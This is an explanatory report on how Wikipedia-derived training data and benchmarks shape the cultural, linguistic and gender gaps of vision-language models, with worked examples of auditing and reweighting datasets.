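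Other tests found similar patterns. In *World in a Frame* (2025), models often mistook African and Asian countries for India or China, and European countries for the United States. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), which tests knowledge of everyday life in different regions, the Chinese model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 95% of picture questions about China correctly and 67% of those about Algeria. The American model Molmo-7B-D scored 84% on China and 85% on the United States. This suggests the developer's choice of data affects which cultures a model knows best. All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes.

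### Retrieval in different languages

Image search has a similar problem with languages. In *Evaluating Perspectival Biases in Cross-Modal Retrieval*, Saengsukhiran, Chomphooyod and colleagues (2025) had models rank captions in 36 languages for the same photographs. All the models tended to rank captions in widely used languages highest, even though captions in other languages were equally relevant.

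They then reversed the task. For a query such as "train" in Thai, a model had to choose among three pictures: one of a train from a country other than Thailand, one from Thailand without a train, and one unrelated to either.

| Model | Right object | Wrong object, culture of the query's language | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L/14 | 51.2% | 40.8% | 8.0% |
| GME-Qwen2-7B | 84.6% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
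| XLM-R-B/16plus | 87.5% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

CLIP chose the culturally familiar wrong picture five times as often as the other wrong picture. If it had simply failed to match the query to a picture, it should have chosen the two about equally often. It seems to have learned that Thai writing goes with Thai-looking pictures without learning what many of the Thai words mean. The XLM-R model, with a text encoder trained to match several languages to the same pictures, showed no such preference on average, although it did worse with Yoruba.

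Training in several languages doesn't remove social stereotypes. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025), Al Sahili, Patras and Purver tested four multilingual models in ten languages, and each had a stronger gender skew than its English-only counterpart. Models that shared one text encoder between languages carried English gender stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender. Balanced captions in a local Wikipedia might therefore not protect its readers from these stereotypes if the model learns most of its associations from English.

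### Has anyone changed only the Wikipedia material?

Most of the studies above concern data from the whole web. To measure Wikipedia's own effect, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with Wikipedia's material and one without, and compare their errors for different places and groups of people. No published study of vision-language models appears to have done this.

The design of *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) comes close to testing whether models inherit the gaps. The paper trained CLIP models on each of six data sources, including WIT, and on an equal mixture. On each test, the model trained on the mixture was less robust than the one trained on the best single source. But the tests measured how well models handle changes in the style or setting of pictures, so they don't show which countries or groups a model trained on WIT would misjudge.

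The closest experiment on cultural gaps added material from Wikidata. In *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025) collected pictures of culturally significant subjects and used a program to write 22 million questions about them, covering 42 countries and 39 languages. A model trained on these questions and on general material scored 5% higher on average than earlier models on tests of cultural knowledge, and did no worse on ordinary tests.

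This is good evidence that Wikimedia's material can help fill gaps. It is weaker evidence about how Wikipedia already affects models, because the team deliberately selected cultural subjects and wrote new questions. The collection also reflects Wikidata's leanings. According to *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), its largest group of subjects is individual people, followed by administrative areas and infrastructure. A model may therefore learn the name of a regional politician but not recognize everyday objects from the region, such as a coconut grater.

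Wikipedia's effect on a language model is hard to measure by training the model on more Wikipedia text. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) gave a small Llama model further training on Wikipedia alone. The model's accuracy fell from 34.7% to 31.3% on one set of questions and from 26.0% to 25.3% on another, probably because it had already memorised much of Wikipedia. *Small edits, large models* (2026) traced how Wikipedia edits by a group of animal welfare advocates influenced language models. It supports the idea that a few volunteers can affect a model, but facts and values in text may spread differently from associations in pictures.

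Removing Wikipedia from a dataset would also be difficult. Other websites copy its text and pictures, and if builders use a concept list drawn from Wikipedia to select image-text pairs, the list still affects which pairs they include after they remove every Wikipedia page.

### The case that Wikipedia does little harm

One could argue that Wikipedia is too small to matter much. All 11.5 million images in WIT would make up about 0.2% of a set of 5 billion. They are also relatively clean, since WIT's builders found very little offensive material. On this view, the open web causes most of the harm, and Wikipedia's named and edited material improves the mixture.

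*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* examined 43 CLIP models and found that only those trained on the largest dataset associated faces with qualities such as trustworthiness as people do. More web data can therefore add subtle prejudices, and replacing some of it with Wikipedia's drier captions might reduce them.

A source with clean text can still have pictures that are unbalanced by gender. About 68% of the faces that Guilbeault and colleagues counted in WIT were male, compared with about 55% of the people with a clear gender label in LAION-400M. The two counts used different methods, and the WIT count covered only social categories. If they are roughly comparable, though, adding Wikipedia's pictures would make the web data slightly more male. For example, adding 10 million people from a source that is 68% male to the 154 million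 in LAION-400M would raise the male share by less than one percentage point.

Averages like this are a poor guide to rare subjects, even though they are the strongest argument for ignoring Wikipedia. If a town has 20 captioned photographs in a training set and 15 come from Wikipedia, Wikipedia largely determines what the model learns about the town. Developers can also repeat good sources during training. *ECLeKTic* (2025) notes that most language models are trained on Wikipedia's text several times, which gives it more influence than its size suggests.

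Wikipedia has even more influence through the concept list. The list may do more good than harm overall, but none of these studies has measured the harm to the subjects it leaves out.

### What this means for users

Models are likely to be worse at identifying where an unlabelled photograph was taken for some regions than for others. The models that Kadiyala and colleagues tested named the right country for about one in eight photographs from Central Africa. Giving a model a short list of possible countries helps, but the user has to know enough about the photograph to write the list. When the wrong options on the list were similar or neighbouring countries, accuracy for Central Africa fell from 68% to 57%.

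Travellers and emigrants may get wrong answers from models because of what is in the background of their photos. In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2026) found that adding a foreign flag to a picture made models much worse at recognising the cultural item in it. A photo app might therefore mislabel the dishes at an Indonesian restaurant in Brazil when a Brazilian flag hangs behind the counter.

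People who search in a less widely used language may get pictures that look local but show the wrong thing. If a shop used a model like CLIP for searches in Thai, a customer looking for a necklace could see Thai masks ranked above foreign necklaces. Testing the search with common words in each supported language would reveal such errors before customers encounter them.

Skewed pictures of occupations can affect teachers, publishers and employers. A teacher who uses Stable Diffusion to generate one picture for each of 20 jobs is likely to get a worksheet that repeats the gender pattern of web captions. The teacher can correct this by naming the gender in some prompts, but a job applicant can't correct a recruiter's photo search that ranks men higher for "engineer", and may never find out.

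The most serious risk is in systems that label people. In tests by Al Sahili and colleagues, the large CLIP model matched 13% of the FairFace portraits with crime-related words, although the cropped faces contained no evidence of crime. A security or moderation tool built on such a model could flag innocent people, and some groups more often than others. Its developers should not offer crime-related labels for faces, because better training data cannot make a face show whether someone is a criminal.

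## What can a test built from Wikipedia show?

Many tests of vision-language models take their pictures, questions or possible answers from Wikipedia and Commons. A model trained on the same material may do well on such a test and still fail on subjects that neither the test nor the training data includes.

### Tests that ask what a picture shows

WIT comes with a simple test in which a model has to match pictures and texts that the builders held back from training. The main score is how often the model ranks the right match first. Srinivasan and colleagues ran the test in batches of 1,000, so a model that guessed would probably be right about once in 1,000 tries.

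The task in Google Landmarks v2 (GLDv2), the Commons-based test from the MetaCLIP 2 comparison, is to name a landmark. *Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2023) describes GLDv2 as 4 million pictures of 200,000 landmarks.

*Open-domain Visual Entity Recognition* (2023) introduced OVEN, which covers many more kinds of subject. It combines 14 existing datasets, including GLDv2, and links their labels to English Wikipedia articles. A model might get a picture of a car in front of a tree with the question "What is the model of the car?", and it has to pick the right article out of 6.06 million. Only 20,549 of these articles have test or training pictures, but the model isn't told which.

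OVEN's score combines accuracy a on subjects that appeared in the task's own training examples with accuracy b on subjects that did not:

score = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

A model therefore can't make up for failure on new subjects by doing well on familiar ones. Google's PaLI-17B, the best model in 2023, got 40.3% and 26.0% on the questions that people had checked, for a combined score of 31.6%. Three people with search engines scored 77.7% on a sample of 100 questions, and needed over four minutes per question.

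Ghonim, Bejgu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-pedia*, built a test of general concepts instead of names. They used the links that editors put in English captions and articles to work out what each picture shows. Then they replaced names with general terms, so a picture of the Colosseum counts as an amphitheatre. They selected 9,837 of the resulting 165,000 concepts and five pictures for each, and two linguists checked the labels. This set, Concept-10k, includes abstract concepts such as feelings and events.

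The best model tested, a version of Google's SigLIP, chose the right concept for 40.3% of the pictures, compared with 83.2% on ImageNet. After further training on other pictures from Concept-pedia, it reached 45.0%. It scored lower than on ImageNet partly because it had to choose from almost ten times as many concepts. The pictures themselves matter less, since two smaller SigLIP models scored only about 5 and 7 points lower on Wikipedia pictures of ImageNet's own concepts than on ImageNet's pictures.

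### Tests that ask for a fact

In InfoSeek, a model might see a picture of the Dominus Flevit Church in Jerusalem and be asked when it was built. The model has to recognise the church and know or look up the year, 1955. The dataset, described in *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023), has 8,900 questions written by people and 1.35 million generated from Wikidata. A language model that saw only the questions got about 5% right, so the pictures are necessary. The best model without access to Wikipedia scored 22.1% on the generated questions and 10.8% on the ones people wrote.

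Encyclopedic-VQA, a test by Mensink and colleagues, has 221,000 question-answer pairs, mostly about plants, animals and landmarks. It marks the section of the Wikipedia article that supports each answer, so researchers can find out where models fail. PaLI got 13.0% right without looking anything up. A system that used the image to search for the article got 48.8%, and one that received the right section got 87.0% of the simpler questions right. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the right article.

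Recent systems usually look up the information they need. *CLIMB* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 39.1% on InfoSeek and 34.8% on Encyclopedic-VQA for an 8-billion-parameter model using retrieved Wikipedia text. A comparable model without retrieval scored 7.8% and 16.9%. *Beyond Visual Similarity* (2026) reports the best results so far among systems of this type, 50.8% and 54.7%. Larger commercial models might do better.

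For *WikiVQABench*, Shbita, Li and Gentile (2026) had a language model write multiple-choice questions from WIT captions and Wikidata facts. Reviewers rejected 2,025 of the 2,369 questions because they contained errors or could be answered from the picture alone. Fifteen models scored between 24.7% and 75.6% on the remaining 344, where guessing would give 25%.

With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points, so the lead of InternVL3-78B (75.6%) over Claude Opus 4.6 (70.3%) is uncertain. Some questions ask for codes from a medical subject index, which hardly anyone would want to know about a photograph.

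### One experiment, two opposite results

Srinivasan and colleagues trained one model on WIT and another of the same kind on Conceptual Captions, the collection of alt text from the web. They tested both on WIT's held-back pictures and on two sets of everyday photographs captioned by paid writers. The table shows how often each model ranked the right match first.

| Training data | WIT test | MS-COCO | Flickr30K |
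|---|---|---|---|
| WIT | 34.6% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Conceptual Captions | 4.8% | 14.5% | 11.1% |

WIT looks about seven times as good as Conceptual Captions on WIT's own test but half as good on MS-COCO, so either result alone would mislead readers about which dataset is better in general.

WIT's many languages explain little of the WIT model's lead on WIT's own test, because the model also led on the English part, where it scored 34.4% and the other model scored 7.2%.

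Srinivasan and colleagues mainly blame the difference between rare names and plain descriptions. In WIT's captions, 72% of the distinct words occur three times or fewer, compared with 43% in Conceptual Captions. Conceptual Captions replaced names with general words, so a caption about two sculptures by a named artist in Bristol would mention only sculptures "by person". This brought the text closer to MS-COCO, whose captions are short and use common words. Learning to connect "Half Dome" with a certain outline does little to help a model with a picture of a dog on a sofa.

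The explanation is plausible, but the model was too simple to show how well Wikipedia's data carries over in general. Its text network added up separate representations of single words and neighbouring pairs, so it lost most of the sentence structure. It also had only one million slots for these words and pairs. WIT's captions alone contain about 868,000 different words, before counting pairs, so many unrelated terms must have shared a slot, and a rare name could easily get mixed up with something else.

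Both models also did badly on everyday photographs with Czech, German and French captions, ranking the right match in the top five less than 1% of the time. The WIT model did so 55% to 60% of the time on WIT's own pictures with text in those languages. A better text network might narrow this gap considerably.

### Has the model already seen the answers?

WIT's training and test sets share no images, but images from the same article can appear in both. If a photographer uploaded ten pictures of a village church with almost the same description, nine might be in the training set and one in the test set. The model could then find the right text because it has learned the church's name and the photographer's wording.

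There is weak evidence that repeated descriptions raise scores on WIT's test. A model trained only on captions from articles scored 12.6%, while one trained only on file descriptions scored 29.3%. Repetition could explain the gap, but the second model also had more training data, because WIT has about twice as many entries with file descriptions as with captions.

The overlap is harder to control with models trained on the open web. OVEN and InfoSeek hold back some subjects, but only from fine-tuning, the last stage of training, when a model is trained on the task itself. Earlier training data may have included those subjects, and even the same pictures. Familiarity with a subject can make a large difference to accuracy. One CLIP-based model in *Open-domain Visual Entity Recognition* correctly identified the subject in 33.6% of pictures whose subjects had appeared in fine-tuning, and in 4.8%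 of the others.

Whether earlier exposure is a flaw depends on what the test is supposed to measure. InfoSeek is partly meant to test what models remember, and remembering that a church dates from 1955 is a form of knowledge. But a model that recognises a famous photograph of the church may not recognise the building from another angle. Testing models on new photographs of the same subjects would distinguish recognising a subject from recognising a familiar photograph.

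Testers can also ask about recent things. *Worldwide LiveVQA* (2026) is a test of up-to-date visual knowledge, and its builders want the community to keep adding questions. The paper reports that models without web search did hardly better than chance. This doesn't show how much memory raises scores on the older tests, and none of the studies described here measured that.

### Gaps that the test and the training data share

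A subject that Wikipedia doesn't cover can be missing from both the training data and the test. The model then doesn't learn the subject, and the test doesn't measure that gap. Test builders also add their own requirements, most of them for good reasons.

| Test | Requirement | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| OVEN | The subject has an article in English | Not measured |
| Encyclopedic-VQA | The subject matches exactly one English article | Kept 80% of species and 50% of landmarks |
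| Encyclopedic-VQA | The article answers the question | On average, kept 4.3 of 10 standard questions per species and 3.4 per landmark |
| Concept-10k | The concept has at least 10 pictures | Not measured |
| WikiVQABench | The kind of fact occurs at least 10 times in the data | Not measured |

The figures for Encyclopedic-VQA are the best evidence of how much such rules can remove. Half of the landmarks dropped out before anyone wrote a question, although some may have had several possible articles rather than none. People then searched each remaining landmark's article for answers to about ten standard questions, such as who founded a monastery, and discarded the questions it didn't answer, so a well-documented monastery gets more questions than an obscure one.

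The list of possible answers can shrink too. *WikiCLIP* (2026) tests its model on OVEN with a list of 2 million illustrated English articles instead of the original 6 million, so articles without pictures can no longer be the answer. The shorter list probably makes the test easier, since a CLIP-based model in the original OVEN experiments became less accurate as the list grew. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

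An invented example shows how misleading a shared gap can be. Suppose a model is right about 90% of the subjects that Wikipedia covers and 40% of those it doesn't cover. If uncovered subjects make up 5% of the test, the score is

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%

Users who ask about covered and uncovered subjects equally often get

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

The test can also lead developers to choose improvements that help these users less. Raising accuracy on uncovered subjects from 40% to 60% would raise accuracy for these users by 10 points, but the test score by only 1 point, to 88.5%. Raising accuracy on covered subjects from 90% to 92% would raise accuracy for these users by only 1 point, but the test score by almost 2, to 89.4%.

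The size of this effect for real products is unknown. It depends on what users photograph, and a travel app and a plant guide would get very different questions.

### Popular subjects can decide the ranking

Even among subjects that Wikipedia covers, the mix of popular and obscure ones in a test can affect which model scores higher. On OVEN, PaLI was much better than the CLIP-based model CLIP2CLIP at recognising subjects whose articles had more than 5,000 page views a month. On those with fewer than 2,500 views, CLIP2CLIP was as good or better. PaLI scored higher overall, but a test with a larger share of obscure subjects might have put CLIP2CLIP first.

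PaLI also tended to give very general answers, which made up 15% of its responses in a sample of 100, compared with 1% for CLIP2CLIP. An answer like "church" is of little use to someone who wants to know which church is pictured.

Concept-10k avoids part of the problem by using five pictures for every concept, but its average still hides large differences between categories. The best SigLIP model without further training recognised 69.2% of the animals, 49.1% of the plants and 19.2% of the legal concepts. Some of the legal concepts may be hard for anyone to recognise in a picture.

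### Whose answer counts as correct?

*Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (Ma, Rayeed and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the official answers agree with the Wikipedia text that models are supposed to use. A language model found no support in that text for the answers to about 22% of InfoSeek's questions and 1% of Encyclopedic-VQA's. InfoSeek takes many answers from Wikidata but has models look them up in Wikipedia, and the two can differ. In one case, the official answer for the weight of a McLaren car was 1,302 kilograms, while the article gave 1,301.

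Chen and colleagues tried to remove answers that weren't in the article. Either their filter missed many, or later researchers use different versions of the articles.

Ambiguous questions were even more common. Ma and colleagues judged 47% of InfoSeek's questions and 59% of Encyclopedic-VQA's to be ambiguous. For example, if a question asks which country or region an animal lives in, "North America" and "United States" may both be right, but only one counts as correct.

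These faults can change which system looks better. On a sample of InfoSeek questions, a system called ReflectiVA scored 37.3% and another called IBA scored 34.5%. After Ma and colleagues repaired the questions and answers, IBA scored 42.4% and ReflectiVA 38.1%. They used language models for the repairs, but two people who answered a sample of the repaired questions from the articles got over 90% right, so most of the repairs seem sound.

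Wikipedia's language editions can disagree, and OVEN, Encyclopedic-VQA and Concept-10k all use the English one. If the English article on a dish names one country as its origin and the article in another language names a neighbouring country, a model that learned the second version would be marked wrong, even if historians are divided. None of these studies counted how often this happens.

A subject whose only Wikipedia articles are in languages other than English can't be an answer in OVEN. Ghonim and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the English edition may give their dataset a cultural bias. English questions can also overstate how well a model will work for many of its users. In *Worldwide LiveVQA*, models with web search were nearly twice as accurate in English as in other languages.

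### What these tests do well

One argument for Wikipedia-based tests is that anyone can check them. Ma and colleagues could find the faults in InfoSeek because the questions and the articles are public. If a company publishes only a score on a private test, outsiders can't tell whether a fifth of the answers are wrong.

The labels can also be good. Ghonim and colleagues had linguists check labels for the same 1,000 concepts in ImageNet and in their own collection, Concept-10k. Where the linguists were confident, they confirmed 95.7% of the labels from Wikipedia and 88.4% of ImageNet's. Where they were unsure, ImageNet did better, with 83.7% against 76.8%. Concept-10k also covers 28 broad categories of meaning, compared with 11 for ImageNet.

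Above all, these tests are a fair measure of encyclopedic knowledge. An app that identifies a lighthouse and tells a visitor when it was automated performs much the same task as a system tested on Encyclopedic-VQA, so it makes sense to test such an app on the contents of an encyclopedia. The score should not be treated as a measure of a model's knowledge of the world in general.

A low score can be more informative than a high one. If a model can't recognise landmarks that have an article and dozens of free photographs, it will probably do no better with landmarks that have neither. But a low score doesn't imply that the model will do badly with everyday objects such as spoons and toothbrushes, which it can learn from the rest of the web.

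### Tests from other sources

Encyclopedia pictures usually have one clear subject, which people's own photographs often lack. Ma and colleagues put a second subject next to the first in InfoSeek's pictures. The search then found the right article at the first attempt in 15% to 20% of cases, down from 43.5%. An empty panel next to the picture reduced the rate to 26.2%, so the unusual layout caused part of the drop, but the second subject lowered the rate further.

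Dollar Street shows household objects that an encyclopedia would rarely picture. It covers about 60 countries but only a few homes in most of them, so a country's result can depend on a handful of families. Because its labels are general English words, a model can do well without knowing the local name for a particular pot or broom.

For GeoDE, people in several world regions photographed 40 kinds of everyday object. The photographs therefore don't reflect the habits of Wikipedia's volunteers, but the method leaves out anyone without a suitable phone and internet access. The test has also become too easy to distinguish between good models, since every model in the MetaCLIP 2 comparison scored above 90%.

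CVQA comes closest to filling the cultural gaps. People from about 30 countries wrote multiple-choice questions about pictures from their cultures, in their own languages and in English. They could ask about things that no encyclopedia explains. However, a small group of writers can't represent a whole country, and multiple-choice questions let models guess. The writers could also use openly licensed pictures from the web, so the test may not be fully independent of Commons.

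WorldVQA, by the AI company Moonshot, includes brands, which copyright often keeps off Commons. It has 3,500 questions in nine categories, and the best models at its release got less than half of them right, according to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*. Moonshot also makes the Kimi models, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

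## How can the gaps be measured and reduced?

A count of pictures shows a gap only when compared with a baseline, and a different baseline can reverse the conclusion. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched the text of WIT's English entries for countries, nationalities and cities. Of the entries they could assign to a country, 14.59% were about the United States. The table compares this share with four rough baselines.

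| Baseline | US share of it | Ratio | What it treats as fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 4.2% | 3.5 | Equal attention for every person |
| English speakers | about 20% | 0.7 | Equal attention for everyone who can read the captions |
| Economic output | about 26% | 0.6 | More attention for richer countries |
| Countries, counted equally | 0.5% | 28 | Equal attention for every country, whatever its size |

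The United States has far too many entries for its population but slightly too few for its number of English speakers. A developer with users all over the world has more reason to use population as the baseline. Economic output is more useful for predicting coverage than for setting a target. Nayeem and Rafiei found a rank correlation of 0.82 between a country's share of economic output and its share of WIT's English entries, but a developer shouldn't include fewer pictures of Kenya because users there are poorer.

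An auditor can also account for how common an object actually is in each country. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) did this for Re-LAION, a safer re-release of LAION's web data. It counted a country as underrepresented if it had less than two thirds of its expected share of pictures. By this measure, 47.5% of countries were underrepresented for houses, 4.9% for islands, and 33.8% on average across eight kinds of subject. The analysis had to leave out 12 other kinds, including kitchens, because reliable statistics on them don't exist.

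For occupations, the target is often either the makeup of the workforce or equal shares for each group. If women hold 90% of nursing jobs, a dataset in which 90% of nurses are women meets the workforce target. Equal shares would weaken a model's association of nursing with women but misrepresent most hospitals. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) leaves the target open in its method because the right one depends on the context.

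Lists of notable people can support opposite conclusions. *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015) describes a comparison with Britannica in which Wikipedia had more biographies of women but was less balanced in whom it left out. In *Filling in the Blanks?*, a review of research on Wikidata, Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues (2025) warn that a poorly chosen comparison can entrench a gap. They also distinguish gaps that editors create from gaps that they inherit. For example, Wikidata inherits a gap if a country elects few women to the European Parliament, and can't correct it. But one study found nine times as many statements about Western artworks as about non-Western ones, a gap the review attributes to editors.

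### An audit, step by step

To audit 100,000 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, a team would first link each picture to a Wikidata item, ideally through the "depicts" field on Commons. If that field is empty, the team can use the article's item, but this would mislabel decorative pictures. Some new articles have no item because people or bots have to add one, as *WikiProject Women in Red/Metrics/Wikidata* explains.

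The team then records place, gender and date. Wikidata can supply the country of a place and the gender and birth date of a person, while the file page gives the date of the photograph. The subject's date and the photograph's date need separate columns, since a photograph from 2015 may show a Roman statue.

If there is no usable item, the caption may name a place. Nayeem and Rafiei give a country four points if the caption contains its name, three for a nationality such as "French" and two for a city, then choose the country with the most points. The rule is easy to inspect, but it would assign "a French restaurant in Tokyo" to France.

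Basu and colleagues had a language model pick out place names, look them up in a geographical database and then choose the country. On 5,000 web captions, 91% of the countries it named were correct, and it found 93% of those it should have. Simple matching against the database was correct about as often when it named a country (90%), but it found only 28% of the countries it should have.

Next, the team should count the pictures with no known location and report their share for each kind of subject. In Re-LAION, 55.1% of the English captions gave no location. The figure was 83.0% for kitchens and 19.8% for flags, so a map based on captions would include a much larger share of the flag pictures than of the kitchen pictures. The team also shouldn't assume that the unlocated pictures come from the same places as the others, because people who photograph their own kitchen have little reason to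 name their country.

The main result is the representation ratio:

ratio = share in the dataset / share in the baseline

A region with 2% of the pictures and 18% of the baseline population has a ratio of 0.11. Slyman uses the natural logarithm of such a ratio for search results, which puts excess and shortage on the same scale. Twice the desired share gives 0.69, and half gives −0.69.

Ratios for small groups are unreliable. Nayeem and Rafiei found only two entries about Angola in their WIT sample, so one more entry would have raised Angola's ratio by half. The team should therefore publish the counts alongside the ratios and combine countries with very small counts.

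The number of pictures is also a poor measure of their variety. Basu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains. Ten identical pictures score 1, ten completely different ones score 10, and five completely different pictures that each appear twice score 5. Norway had more pictures than Mexico in Re-LAION but a lower score, because most of Norway's pictures showed mountains, bridges and other scenery.

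Finally, people check a sample by hand. A random sample of 500 pictures would include only about ten from a region that makes up 2% of the dataset, so drawing the same number from each region, say 100, is better. The sample should also include pictures without a known location, to see what the program missed.

The team can compare its results with the monthly figures on gender, time and geography that Meta-Wiki lists. The Wikimedia Phabricator bug report *content gap metric (gender) error* links to the current files and mentions an outdated set, so the team should check the date of any copy. It can practise on the biographies and images that Beytía and colleagues have published.

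### Label errors and faces

Labeling errors can make a gap appear where none exists. An older program for finding place names that Basu and colleagues tested found 57% of the countries in ordinary web captions, but only 21% in Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with small economies. The two kinds of text differ, so the country may not be the only cause of the lower rate. But if the program missed mentions of poorer countries, an auditor who relied on it could wrongly conclude that a dataset underrepresents them.

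If a region has 10% of the pictures, and a program finds 60% of those and 90% of all others, the region's measured share is 6/(6 + 81), or about 7%. The team can use the hand-checked sample to estimate these detection rates and correct the result.

Labelling faces also raises ethical problems, because a stranger's guess can differ from how a person identifies. Slyman adds that most datasets with such labels treat gender as binary and omit disability and national origin.

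Girrbach and colleagues needed such labels to show which groups LAION-400M pairs with words about crime, so refusing all of them would rule out audits like this one. A reasonable compromise is to use Wikidata's gender statements for named people and to record only "perceived" gender for strangers. The team should publish totals rather than a label for each face, because a searchable list of people's supposed ethnicity could help someone target a minority. The team has no good reason to guess anyone's religion or sexual orientation.

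### Reweighting: an invented example

Suppose the region with 18% of the baseline population has 2,000 of the 100,000 pictures. The team can make each of them count more in training. If the other 98,000 pictures keep a weight of 1, the region's pictures need a weight of

w = (0.18 × 98,000) / (0.82 × 2,000) ≈ 10.8

With this weight, the region accounts for 18% of the total. But the dataset now depends heavily on a few pictures, and the effective sample size shows how much this costs:

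effective size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

The weights add up to about 119,500 and their squares to about 329,400, so the effective sample size is about 43,400. An average over the weighted set is roughly as precise as one over 43,400 equally weighted pictures. The region still has only 2,000 distinct pictures, and if none shows a kitchen, the training data will contain no kitchen from there, however large the weight.

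A smaller weight is a possible compromise. A weight of 3 keeps the effective size at about 93,200 but raises the region's share to only 5.8%. The team could also keep all 2,000 pictures from the region and discard others until the region's share reaches 18%, which would leave about 11,100 pictures in total. Reaching 18% without weights or deletions would take about 19,500 new pictures from the region.

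### Which remedy for which gap?

| Remedy | Gap it can narrow | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or balancing | Uneven shares of labelled groups | Subjects with few or no pictures |
| Fairness-aware removal of duplicates | Skew that ordinary duplicate removal adds | Subjects missing from the collection |
| More language editions | Subjects that English editors leave out | Subjects without published sources |
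| Pictures from local communities | Everyday objects and places without free pictures | Copyrighted works |
| Licensed pictures | Film stills, modern art, press portraits | Things that professionals rarely photograph |
| Synthetic pictures | Unusual combinations of familiar things | Local details that the generator never learned |
| Better Wikipedia coverage | Notable subjects without an article | Subjects that fail the notability test |

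Balancing has been tested most thoroughly for gender. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained over 150 models for this purpose. In the training data, they measured how strongly each occupation was linked to gender:

link = |P(occupation | man) − P(occupation | woman)|

Their algorithm then removed about 10% of the image-text pairs to weaken these links and even out the numbers of men and women. They removed pairs instead of weighting them because earlier research had found that removal tends to work better.

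The researchers tested a model by showing it a picture of a man and one of a woman and asking which showed, for example, a nurse. For the occupation with the largest bias, the gap between the two answers fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points on FairFace portraits and from 28.4 to 20.5 on more everyday pictures. About three quarters of the bias remained, even though the data had far more pictures of women than our imaginary dataset has of its region.

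The balanced model was slightly better at classifying pictures and matching them with captions when the data had been carefully filtered. But with less filtering, balancing made matching worse because it had removed many pictures of people.

The models' general tendency to choose "man" over "woman" fell sharply even when only the last tenth of training used balanced data. The links between gender and occupation weakened gradually as the time spent on balanced data increased, so a developer can't rely on a short period of balanced data at the end of training to correct them.

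#### Removing duplicates with care

Developers often remove near-duplicate pictures from training data to save computing time. The usual method groups similar pictures and keeps one from each group, regardless of who the picture shows. Slyman's FairDeDup instead keeps the picture that best matches the description of a person that is least represented so far, such as "an older woman with dark skin".

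Ordinary removal and FairDeDup each halved LAION-400M. Slyman then tested how well models recognised people in 52 roles, such as occupations. In the role with the largest gender gap, the difference in recognition rates was 30.3 percentage points with all the data, 34.6 after ordinary removal and 29.8 with FairDeDup. FairDeDup avoided widening the gap but hardly improved on the full data. The average gap between middle-aged and younger people grew from 6.3 to 7.5 points. Choosing the pictures took about an hour on one 32-processor machine, but analysing and grouping them beforehand took more computation.

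#### Adding languages

Other language editions have pictures that the English one lacks. In a separate WIT comparison by Nayeem and Rafiei, the US share was 20.0% in English and 8.5% in a balanced mixture of French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The ten largest economies still had 53.5% of the located entries in the mixture, which is unsurprising given its languages.

Builders should therefore choose languages according to the gap they want to close. In Basu and colleagues' study of Re-LAION, South America accounted for 1.8% of the located English captions but 26.4% of the Spanish ones. Adding German captions would do little to improve South America's coverage. Each added language also requires labelling tools that work in it, and many small Wikipedia editions have few captions to add.

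Adding missing local names to the English concept list may be the easiest way to improve datasets that use one, because it requires no new photographs.

#### New photographs, licences and synthetic pictures

Local people can fill gaps that no selection method can, because they can photograph things nobody has uploaded, such as a broom or a family meal. GeoDE and Dollar Street, used mainly as tests, show that this is practical on a modest scale. At a made-up price of 2 dollars per checked picture, the 19,500 pictures in the example would cost about 39,000 dollars. The same correction to a dataset of 5 billion pictures would need almost a billion new ones, so builders of web-scale datasets can use local photography only for selected subjects. They also need consent from the people pictured and should let communities refuse.

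Buying licences can help fill the gaps that copyright creates, such as the lack of professional portraits and of photographs of recent French buildings. However, a builder who may train on agency pictures often can't republish them, so outsiders can't check the data. Agencies also photograph what they expect to sell, so their archives may share Wikipedia's bias towards famous people and places. It isn't yet known how much licensed pictures would improve a model's coverage.

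Synthetic pictures are easy to make, but those from older generators lack variety. Basu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.3 to make 250 pictures for each combination of country and subject, such as cars in India. Real pictures were 2.7 times as varied on average. The synthetic ones looked fairly realistic but covered almost none of the range of the real ones, and the Indian cars tended to be old and dilapidated. Newer generators may well do better. Even so, synthetic pictures are safer for showing more women as engineers, since women and engineers are both common in training data, than for showing a festival that appears there in only a few photographs.

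#### Improving Wikipedia itself

Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red began in July 2015, when about 15.5% of the English edition's biographies were about women. Smith's *Celebrating a Milestone* reports that the share passed 20% in December 2024, with 408,183 of 2,040,570 biographies. The project's figure for 20 June 2026 is 20.38% of 2,135,812 biographies, slightly below the 21% expected from earlier growth. The last two counts used different tools, which may explain part of the slowdown.

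These figures imply that about 27,000 of the 95,000 biographies added between the two counts, or 28%, were about women. If that continued, the overall share would approach 28%. Even if every new biography were about a woman, reaching 50% would take nearly 1.3 million more biographies, or about 70 years at the current rate. Small editions can change faster. *Global gender differences in Wikipedia readership* (2020) notes that most biographies in the Welsh edition are about women.

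The effect on an image dataset is smaller still. If 39% of the 27,000 new biographies have pictures, as English biographies do in Beytía and colleagues' data, they add about 10,500 illustrated biographies of women.

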